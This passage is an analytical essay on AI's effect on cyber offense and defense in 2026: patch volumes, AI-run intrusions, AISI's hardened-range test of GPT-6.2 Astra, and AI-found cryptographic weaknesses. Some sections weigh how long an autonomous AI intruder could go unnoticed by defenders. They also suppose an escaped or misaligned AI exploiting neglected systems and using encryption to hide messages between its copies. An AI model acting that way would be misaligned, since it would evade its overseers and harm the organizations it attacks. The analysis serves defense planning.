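Microsoft's monthly releases give a better idea of what a rich owner can do. Most of its fixes come out on the second Tuesday of each month. The Record's *Microsoft's massive Patch Tuesday releases continue as AI reshapes bug discovery* gives the figures from May to August 2026, CyberScoop the one for September, and Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) those for October and November:

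| Month of 2026 | Flaws that Microsoft fixed |
|---|---|
| May | 137 |
| June | 206 |
| July | 622 |
| August | 419 |
| September | 974 |
| October | more than 1,400 |
| November | 1,093 |

A year earlier Microsoft had averaged about 100 fixes a month, and its record for a whole year was about 1,250. Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase. Other companies have sped up too. Adobe now releases security fixes twice a month, and Google released more than 900 fixes in June, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported in July.

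A leader's hardening effort will therefore probably succeed first in software owned by a few large companies. The open-source code underneath it needs other help, such as money for maintainers or staff who can take over the reviewing. Anthropic seems to have drawn the same lesson, since it said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

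### How a fix can help attackers

Attackers can find the flaw that an update fixes by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. If the new version rejects file names longer than 255 characters, for example, a longer name probably does something dangerous in the old version. Attackers can then break into any computer that doesn't have the update. Security workers call the day after Microsoft releases its security updates "Exploit Wednesday".

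Building an exploit for a fixed flaw used to take skill and time, so many such flaws were never used in an attack. Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and administrators use the ratings to decide which patches to install first. But Satnam Narang of the security firm Tenable told Krebs on Security that Mythos Preview had built working exploits for 13 of 14 known flaws rated "less likely" or "unlikely". The ratings assume human attackers, and if AI can exploit nearly all the flaws, administrators will have to install nearly every patch quickly.

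Installing updates quickly also has risks. Krebs on Security suggested that home users might wait a few days to install the July update, because a release with so many changes could make their computers unstable. A hospital or power company has even more reason to test an update first, because a failed update can stop its work just as an attack can.

Suppose a flaw affects a million computers. If the maker releases a fix, 60 percent of owners install it at once and the rest take a month. During that month, attackers have a 90 percent chance of working out the flaw from the fix. The table compares the average number of computers open to attack that month if the maker releases the fix with the average number if it keeps the flaw secret. The numbers are invented.

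| Attackers' chance of finding the flaw themselves | If the maker keeps it secret | If the maker releases the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 360,000 |
| 36% | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| 90% | 900,000 | 360,000 |

When attackers are far behind the leader, as in the first row, releasing a fix can more than triple the exposure for a month, all of it among owners who are slow to patch. When attackers have nearly caught up, releasing the fix is clearly better. The temporary rise in exposure does not justify withholding fixes, because slow owners will need that month to patch whenever a fix is released, and it is safer for them to have it while attackers are still bad at turning fixes into exploits. If the leader waits until followers can find the flaws themselves, owners lose time they could have used to patch.

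So far, attackers have not taken much visible advantage of the large number of fixes. The Record noted in August that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly fixed flaws, and CyberScoop found no matching surge in zero-day attacks in September. Microsoft fixed roughly 1,090 flaws in November, and attackers had been exploiting only one of them before the fix.

Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, warns that fewer exploited zero-days do not mean fewer attacks. He works for a program that buys reports of flaws from researchers, and he thinks the drop makes sense because AI is better at working backward from a fix to the flaw than at finding and exploiting flaws in software whose source code is secret. If that is right, AI is moving attacks from before the fix to after it. Owners who update quickly become safer, while those who update slowly may be worse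 off.

### The case that defenders win in the long run

Anthropic hopes the program will give defenders a permanent advantage. One argument for this is that any piece of software has a finite number of flaws. The best evidence for that argument comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its code is among the most heavily examined in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Of Mythos Preview's five reports about curl, only one described a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. The lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI interprets the result as evidence that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found.

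Both readings leave open whether a later model would find more. But in Firefox, a much larger program, a later model did find more. After Mozilla had repaired the flaws that Opus 4.6 found, a search with Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two programs is that defenders can use today's tools to find all the flaws in a small, stable program, but not yet in a browser.

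Defenders also have better access to their own software. A company can search its source code, which programmers wrote to be readable, while outsiders usually have only the compiled version, which consists of processor instructions and is much harder to read. This advantage is shrinking because AI models can now find flaws in compiled code, as they did many times in the Windows experiment by Kim and colleagues. Defenders of open-source software never had this advantage, because attackers can read the source code too.

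Being able to search first gives the maker a more lasting advantage. Many of Anthropic's partners now use the model to check new code before they release it. When they catch a flaw then, they still have to write and test a fix, but they don't have to disclose anything, and no owner has to install an update. An attacker with the same AI has to repeat a search the maker has already done, or pay for a much longer one. The maker can also spread the cost over all its customers, so a $1 million search adds ten cents to the price of a program with ten million buyers.

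Makers can also rule out whole kinds of flaws. Many attacks depend on a memory error, in which a program reads or writes data outside the space it has set aside. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. About two-thirds of the roughly 95 vulnerability records that Anthropic lists from its program describe memory errors. Rewriting old programs in such languages used to be too expensive, but Anthropic says AI can now take on this work. A rewrite would not have prevented the wolfSSL flaw, which came from a failure to check certificates properly.

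### Proving that software is secure

In formal verification, programmers write a precise specification of what a program must and must not do, then construct a mathematical proof that the code obeys it. A computer checks every step of the proof. The proof covers every possible input, including ones no tester would think of, whereas ordinary tests try only some of them.

A correct proof rules out every violation of the specification, however capable the attacker is, which no search can do. For the verified code, the defender therefore knows it has reached the saturation that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

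The main difficulty in proving software correct has been the labor required. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system. It took about 20 person-years for roughly 9,000 lines of code, whereas Linux has tens of millions. AI could take over this work more safely than most other work, because the checking program rejects a wrong proof no matter who wrote it. This also reduces the problem of trust between a leader and everyone else. A foreign electric utility that refused to let the leader's AI into its network could still accept verified code from that AI, if it understood the specification and trusted the checker.

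A proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification. If the specification for a banking program omits the rule that users must not see other customers' balances, a program that reveals them can still pass. The proof for seL4 also assumes that the hardware works as documented, but real processors sometimes leak data in undocumented ways. Verified code removes many points of attack, but attackers can still look for others, such as an employee who can be tricked into giving out a password.

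### Machines and organizations that stay behind

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* accepts that well-equipped companies may benefit from formal verification, but argues that most organizations can't. These "trailing-edge organizations" depend on old software, employ too few security staff and are slow to install fixes. Many have been safe so far because attacking them wasn't worth a criminal's time. If AI makes attacks much cheaper, they lose that protection, and matching the speed of today's best defenders may no longer be enough.

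This is a worse problem for a leader than it appears from the totals for Microsoft or Firefox. A city's water company may run current Windows in the office and a twenty-year-old controller at the pumps. The controller's maker may have gone out of business, or may offer updates that require shutting down the plant. The leader's AI can find flaws in the controller, but publishing them would help attackers, and the owner may have no patch to install.

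New software is a separate difficulty. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggests that AI could bring both more products to defend and better designs. He may be right, since the two could happen in different programs. A large software company can have its best model check everything before release, so it can release more code without leaving more flaws open. But a small business that asks an AI to build its booking system may never check the result, and no outside researcher will either.

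Owners of machines they can't update still have options. Anthropic recommends established controls that don't depend on any one fix arriving in time, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. The water company could also disconnect the controller from the internet or put a newer device in front of it that blocks suspicious commands. It may eventually have to buy a new controller. If it can't afford one, a leader that wants the pumps safe may have to pay for it, which might do more good than searching for another thousand flaws in software that already gets regular updates.

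## AI-run intrusions in 2026 and the organizations they hit

In autumn 2026 a few companies had the strongest AI and restricted what customers could do with it. Software makers had been using such models for months to fix their products, while many attackers had to use cheaper ones. Governments in Britain, Japan and the United States still reported more attacks or more victims, which suggests that a lead in AI is not enough to protect everyone else.

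### The rise in attacks

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) attributes the rise to attackers' use of programs that direct an AI model through an intrusion with little human help. Programmers wrote these tools so that organizations could test their own defenses. Attackers combine them with cheap open-weight models, or with commercial models they access through illegal resellers. Some attackers may therefore have been using an AI leader's own models.

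Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But the tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. An AI can search everything an organization has connected to the internet and find, within minutes, a mistake that might have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks are noisy, so defenders can detect them easily, though the NCSC warns that later tools may be quieter.

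The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI. The company's Eric Loui told a conference in November that many of these groups manage well enough with older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

Japan has the best monthly figures. They come from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of personal data leaks that businesses reported after someone broke into their systems:

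| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports known to affect more than 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 10 |
| May | 163 | 3 |
| June | 185 | 8 |
| July | 212 | 5 |
| August | 235 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 17 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 45 |

The number of reports per day rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in early October. There were 1,256 reports in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

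These figures count reports rather than attacks. A company and the contractor that handles its data may both report the same breach, so one break-in at a large contractor could produce many reports. The commission also doesn't record whether attackers used AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, and the timing fits what the NCSC saw. The figures are strong evidence that breaches increased, but weaker evidence of how much AI contributed to the increase.

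On December 5 the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October against organizations around the world, including governments and police forces. The FBI named no victims or culprits, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). Earlier that week the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

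Followers with weaker AI therefore still did harm. The known damage consists of outages, stolen data and compromised systems, which a leader could tolerate if its only goal were to rule out catastrophe. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, so the autumn attacks are only indirect evidence about an AI acting for itself. But over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic methods. A misaligned AI looking for money or computers could start with the same neglected systems that criminals exploit.

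### Why defenders use AI less freely

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture and one of the three officials behind the November report, had predicted in September that attackers would gain more from AI than defenders, at least for a while. His essay, the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political. These are mostly office politics, in which someone has to fund a repair, someone has to approve it, and everyone else has to put up with the disruption.

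*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) argues that automated systems do well at tasks with a clear signal of success, such as break-ins, which either work or don't. A defender's AI often can't tell whether it has succeeded, since an organization that suffers no attack this month may have been well protected or just lucky. It also has to work on systems that people are using, where a repair that cuts off remote access can do as much harm as an attack, so a human has to weigh each action and answer for it.

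The consequences of errors matter more here than the quality of the AI. If an attacker's AI makes 1,000 attempts and 99 percent fail, the attacker still has ten successes and loses almost nothing from the failures. A defender whose AI makes 1,000 changes and gets 99 percent right still has to explain ten broken systems to the board. A better AI would break fewer, but the board may not let it make changes until it has a long record of safe ones.

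Outages in the United States this autumn suggest that this caution is reasonable. Services from Microsoft and several federal agencies failed, and officials attributed most of the disruption to technical problems, not attacks. Johnson reports that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have contributed.

The FBI is more willing to automate. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bureau wants defenders to contain AI attacks automatically but keep human approval for payments. This is partly compatible with Chismon's view. The NCSC suggests judging an automatic action by the reach, severity and predictability of its effects, how critical the system is, and whether staff can undo the action. Disconnecting one office laptop for an hour would easily pass this test, but blocking all outside traffic to a hospital might not.

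Chismon still considers safe autonomous defense unsolved and advises organizations not to wait for it. They can start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarize reports of new threats for human analysts. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system in which AI agents will look for and fix weaknesses in government networks and essential services.

### How much good practice would prevent

The NCSC's November report also says that good security practice can prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. This can be true even if AI favors attackers, as Chismon claims, because effective defenses exist but organizations struggle to put them in place. Defense against these attackers may even be cheap for organizations that have done so, but many of the victims had not.

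If every organization followed good practice, attacks would probably fall by less than "nearly everything" implies. Attackers choose the easiest way in, so if the easy ways were closed everywhere, some attackers would give up and others would try something harder. The NCSC also learns mainly about attacks that someone notices, and stealthy ones may be harder to prevent. Its finding is reliable as advice to an organization facing this autumn's attackers, but it doesn't cover a follower with a much more capable AI.

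### Stronger models against a hardened network

On December 1, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of stronger models, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated network for an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with a security company and had the NCSC review the design. Unlike the small, weakly defended simulated network that Claude Mythos Preview got through in April, Zero Energy has no route planted for the model to find.

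*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network whose protections include a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that automatically blocks malicious programs. The models had no login details. AISI told them to take control of the research part of the network and let them choose the method. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

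| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

AISI had spent five months on the network and expected it to stay difficult for longer. Twelve successes in a row are also unlikely to be luck, because a model that succeeded only 78 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of doing that. But all twelve runs were against the same network, so they are good evidence of how reliably the model can break into that network and much weaker evidence of how many others it could break into.

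Several features of the test made the task easier. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. AISI had also turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates. Other features could have made the task harder, since the network had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, which most companies have. AISI regards the result as a minimum because a larger budget or human guidance might take the models further.

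OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the public can't expect the same results from the version it uses. This difference matters less to a leader worried about a hostile developer or a misaligned AI.

The test's most important omission is that no security team or defensive AI was watching for intruders and responding, although automatic protections were running. Thesis9 points out in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that the test therefore can't show whether the models would have escaped notice, kept their access or caused serious harm on a live network.

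The calculation below shows how much a watchful team could matter if it had the same chance of noticing the intruder every hour. The hourly chances are invented, and the run times are GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest and the two models' medians.

| Length of the intrusion | Chance of staying unnoticed at 2% per hour | At 10% per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 90% | 57% |
| 15.4 hours | 73% | 20% |
| 42.6 hours | 42% | 1% |

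An alert team would almost always detect the slower model but would miss the faster one about one time in five. Each faster model gives defenders less time to notice it. A model that expected to be watched might also work more slowly and quietly, which it had no reason to do in Zero Energy.

Detecting an intrusion is only useful if someone acts on it. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which CISA's own testers got into the networks of a water facility and a government organization. The water facility quickly isolated them, while the government organization failed to act on its security alerts. Better software would not have helped the government organization much unless the software could also respond on its own, and Chismon thinks that kind of automation is not ready.

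KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's security standards. The agency expects defenders who are looking for such attacks to be able to detect them. It does not take the AISI result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

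### How quickly the ability spreads

AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed models at hacking. Based on this, the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach hacking capabilities similar to those of the Astra models during 2027.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time in November. Thesis9 notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so the real improvement may be smaller. A developer a few months behind the leader could still make a similar improvement.

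The developer of an open-weight model can try to limit its hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The effect may be small, because much of hacking is ordinary programming and knowledge of how computers work, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the previous model scored 40 percent on a hacking test, and that the new one would score 90 percent without filtering and 80 percent with it. Filtering would then prevent only a fifth of the improvement. And because the parameters are public, a determined user can train the model on the missing material.

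Filtering is still worthwhile if it takes few resources, since it may stop some careless or unskilled attackers. But a leader shouldn't count on followers' filtering to give it much more time for repairs.

The attackers behind the autumn rise needed only cheap models and the tools that direct them, and those tools would have been difficult to take away. The best known is ARTEX, which its makers released for free in July for testing defenses. It disappeared from GitHub on October 8. ThreatRoundup cites The Hacker News's count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers, but the removal didn't stop the tool from spreading.

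Preemption has the same problem once a model or tool is public. Destroying the data centers of a company that has released an open-weight model would delay its next model but would not delete copies of the current one. A leader using force to stop followers has to act before they publish. It has to rely on hardening and deterrence against anyone who already has a copy.

### Organizations that relied on being ignored

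Much of that hardening has to happen in the many trailing-edge organizations that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes. The paper cites a 2025 British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Forty percent asked for a second proof of identity at login, and 19 percent had trained staff in security in the previous year. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC asked organizations to patch internet-exposed systems within hours.

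According to the paper, these businesses were acting fairly rationally, because an attack took skilled labor, skilled attackers were scarce, and police sometimes caught them by recognizing their habits and tools. AI reduces the labor, lets less skilled people attack, and leaves fewer personal traces for investigators.

In a hypothetical case, suppose a clinic would pay a ransom of $50,000, and an attack costs a criminal $10,000 in time. The attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20 percent, so the clinic can deter a criminal who cares about profit by keeping the chance below that. If AI reduces the cost of the attack to $200, the clinic has to keep the chance below 0.4 percent, which requires defenses fifty times as good as before.

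Trailing-edge organizations lack more than money. Equifax, a large American credit bureau, had a security department and regular audits. In March 2017 the makers of a program it used announced a serious flaw, and the government alerted the company. Staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and stayed for 76 days, taking records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had done neither in time. The flaw was public and the fix was free, so a better AI for finding flaws would not have helped. An AI that kept track of Equifax's machines might have helped if the company had allowed it to do so.

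The people whose records Equifax lost had no say in its security. Companies pay only part of the cost of a breach, so they tend to spend less on preventing one than would be best for everyone. That is a reason for governments, or an AI leader with money to spare, to pay for some of that prevention.

How much the weakest organizations matter depends on what an attacker wants. A criminal, or an escaped AI that needs money and somewhere to run, can use almost any victim. Such an attacker can choose the least protected organizations, so making the best-defended banks safer changes little. An attacker that wants to shut down a country's electricity has to get into particular companies, or into suppliers that those companies trust. A leader that mainly fears this second kind of attack can start by securing far fewer organizations.

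Criminal attacks may push some organizations to improve their security. Johnson reports that Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but clears the brush that made it so dangerous. Companies tend to spend much more on security after an attack. But criminals choose targets they can profit from, so a clinic that pays ransoms will improve its defenses long before a pumping station that nobody has found a way to make money from, even though an attacker that wanted to do harm might choose the pumping station first.

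## Cryptography as the strongest example of defense

A clinic that installs updates late can still encrypt its records so well that no intelligence agency could read them by guessing the key. Encryption scrambles data with a secret key, a string of bits, each 0 or 1. It is the standard example of defense dominance because a defender can multiply the attacker's work with almost no extra effort.

Each bit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work of a brute-force attack, in which the attacker tries every key. The table assumes an attacker who can try 10^18 keys a second.

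| Key length in bits | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 56 (the American standard of 1977) | 0.07 seconds |
| 80 | 14 days |
| 128 (common today) | 10^13 years |
| 256 | 4 × 10^51 years |

Trying every 128-bit key would take nearly 800 times the age of the universe. If AI made the attacker's computers a trillion times faster, the search would take about 11 years, but adding 40 bits to the key would cancel the gain. In AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, doubling the key from 128 to 256 bits requires about 40 percent more computation from the defender.

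This protects the clinic only against someone who has to guess the key. An intruder who controls one of its computers can copy the key, or read the records after a doctor has unlocked them. Encryption protects anyone who uses it. It helps followers hide their training runs from the leader, and an escaped AI could use it to hide messages between its copies.

### The assumption that there is no shortcut

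The times in the table hold only if no shortcut can find the key with far less work than trying every possible key. Nobody has proved this for any widely used encryption standard. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow doesn't expect AI to answer it soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

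Some encryption methods depend on more fragile assumptions than others. With AES, both sides need the same secret key before they start. Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate securely, as when a customer first visits a bank's website, but it needs a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other. In RSA, a common public-key method, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product seems to be hard.

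Mathematicians already know shortcuts for factoring, the problem RSA relies on. The American standards agency, NIST, estimates that a 2,048-bit RSA key is only about as strong as a 112-bit key for a cipher like AES. Matching a 256-bit key takes about 15,000 bits, so RSA keys have to grow much more than AES keys for the same gain in strength. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) calls the assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky and warns that AI mathematics might break it. Ciphers like AES might survive, but without public-key encryption a bank would have to give each customer a secret key in advance, perhaps on a card.

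The one-time pad needs no such assumption. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses that key again. Suppose an attacker intercepts six scrambled letters. One possible key turns them into ATTACK, another into DEFEND, and there is a key for every other six-letter string. All the keys are equally likely, so trying them all doesn't reveal which message was sent, however fast or intelligent the attacker is.

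The pad is secure but inconvenient. Someone has to deliver a secret key as long as all the messages it will encrypt, and reusing the key is dangerous. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviet Union had used pads twice. Two governments could protect a hotline this way, but a bank could hardly supply pads to millions of customers.

More computing power barely helps an attacker guess a long key. A shortcut for breaking the encryption would take a new mathematical idea, though, and AI has become very good at finding those.

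### Weaknesses that AI found in 2026

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The other is a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a cipher that scrambles data in at least ten rounds. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Neither attack affected any system in use.

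The HAWK result is much easier for other people to check than the AES result. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtler speedup. A computer-checked proof can help, but a human expert still has to confirm that the theorem expresses the intended claim. A leader that warns others about a weakness may therefore have to ask them for some trust, unless the attack is already practical.

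On November 30 Anthropic published another attack, on some of the lattice problems that underlie much post-quantum encryption. Post-quantum encryption is a newer kind meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break RSA if built large enough. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026) thinks the result poses no immediate threat but is too important to dismiss. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, reports that Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT also said it would not threaten today's encryption.

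The findings that alarmed the US government are still secret. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their tests of unreleased models had, independently of each other, turned up weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These are flaws in the mathematics of the methods, not mistakes in particular programs, so they have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

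The companies did not name the affected methods. These are probably public-key methods such as RSA, since the companies recommend moving to post-quantum standards that rest on different mathematics. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the laboratories have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

A weakness can be serious without being an immediate threat. Suppose breaking a system takes 2^112 steps, and a new attack makes this a billion times easier. At 10^18 steps a second, the time falls from about 160 million years to 60 days. A criminal with a few rented computers still can't do it, but a follower with enormous data centers might.

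Cryptographers have mostly responded calmly. Experts told Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though they urged businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less reassuring, predicting that some of the laboratories' unreleased algorithms would break systems now in use (quoted in Zvi 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*).

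### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis means for encryption

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used since 1999 to argue that many problems are hard. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(c × n) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

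A computer can translate the search for an encryption key into a problem like this, so a truly fast 3-SAT algorithm would break most encryption. The new one is not fast. Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from less important factors, it is 2 raised to a constant times:

n × log(log n) / √(log n)

This eventually grows more slowly than c × n for any fixed c, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But the difference is small at realistic sizes. With a million variables, base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, the exponent falls from 1,000,000 for brute force to about 967,000. Older algorithms for 3-SAT already reduce it to roughly 390,000.

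The real constant is worse, and Anthropic's version beats brute force only above 10^10000 variables, according to Voss's *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (2026). The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write such a problem down. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the best practical method for these problems.

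RSA's history also shows that encryption can remain secure after this kind of result. For decades, the best published attack on RSA has run in less than exponential time, and users have responded with longer keys. The main encryption standards never depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis concerns the hardest cases of a problem as its size grows, whereas a cipher needs typical keys of one particular length to be hard to find.

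The refutation does make experts' failure to disprove an assumption a weaker reason to trust it. Researchers had relied on the hypothesis for 27 years before AI refuted it. Factoring has had more scrutiny, from people with much stronger motives to succeed, but confidence that it is hard rests on the same sort of evidence. In December, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) concluded in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that, on present evidence, the mathematical foundations of digital security were not crumbling.

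### Whether the leader should keep looking

The National Security Agency (NSA) both breaks codes and protects American government systems. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked the two companies to stop this research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. One fear among intelligence officials, according to VandeHei, was that China could steal the findings.

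The companies' joint statement endorsed Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and it announced no pause. Yet *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. OpenAI had reportedly paused too. The NSA was considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at important findings.

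Goldwasser wants researchers to allow time for systems to be repaired before they publish an attack, but does not want research to slow down. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed. If friendly researchers stop trying, the method doesn't become stronger, and its users don't learn about weaknesses that a hostile laboratory may find. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

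This argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and would soon find the same weakness. If they are years behind, the leader's files may be their quickest route to an attack, and the NSA has a better case. The two positions differ little in practice, because the reported request would let a small team continue. The companies, for their part, have restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods.

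A pause by American companies also would not slow a laboratory in another country. It would be useful mainly if defenders used the extra months to replace the weak methods.

### How long replacement takes

The move to post-quantum encryption began long before the AI findings:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Peter Shor shows that a large quantum computer could break RSA |
| 2016 | NIST asks cryptographers to propose replacements |
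| 2024 | NIST publishes its first post-quantum standards |
| January 2027 | NSA deadline for new purchases for national security systems |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems |
| 2035 | Last government deadlines |

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the 2024 and 2035 dates. The 2035 date is eleven years after NIST published standards that anyone could use. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migrations to take several years, and brought them forward after the discoveries. As with software fixes, a rich owner can move quickly, but a leader also depends on everyone else migrating.

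The change isn't possible on some equipment. Many devices check a digital signature before they accept new firmware, the basic software that runs them. An attacker who can forge the signature can install their own firmware. NSA (2026) guidance warns that the part of the device that checks signatures may be difficult or impossible to update, so the owner may have to replace the hardware.

Secrets need protection even earlier than signatures. A forged signature is useful only while devices still accept the old method, but an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them years later. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting such data. The cryptographer Michele Mosca suggested a simple test, which is that defenders are too late if:

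years the data must stay secret + years to replace the encryption > years until an attack works

If medical records must stay private for ten years and a hospital needs five years to change its encryption, it has to start at least fifteen years before an attack becomes possible. If the leader's AI finds an attack that followers will probably find in two years, a hospital that hasn't started is already thirteen years late. Preemption would protect every record only if it delayed the followers by the full thirteen years.

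A leader may not get even two years' warning, because a follower that finds the weakness first can read other people's messages without leaving a trace. Germany kept using its Enigma cipher machine throughout the Second World War, unaware that the Allies were reading many of its messages.

The new methods could also fail. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a post-quantum method that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Defenders can reduce this risk by encrypting with an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. They can also build systems whose algorithms are easy to replace. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats this flexibility as a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm.

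Willison (2026) quotes Green, who wrote in July that AI codebreaking could hardly have come at a better time, because the world was already choosing new algorithms and could test them before depending on them. This would not hold if AI undermined all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on at once. The timing was mostly luck, since fear of quantum computers had led cryptographers to prepare replacements before AI found the weaknesses. A leader that discovers a flaw in some other defense may have to invent a replacement before it can fix the flaw.

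## Pandemic pathogens and the speed of protection

The world had to develop vaccines, its main defense against COVID-19, after the outbreak had started. The American company Moderna finalized its vaccine design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, according to Gigafact. But American regulators did not authorize the vaccine until December, and most of the world's people waited much longer for a dose.

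An AI leader would face the same delays if a follower used AI to make a new pathogen. However quickly the leader's AI designed a vaccine, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and agree to take it.

### Where the eleven months went

The early dates below come from Gigafact, the date of Moderna's application comes from PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2021* (2021), and the last date comes from Bancel (2020), *Moderna’s mRNA Vaccine Against COVID-19 Receives FDA Emergency Use Authorization*.

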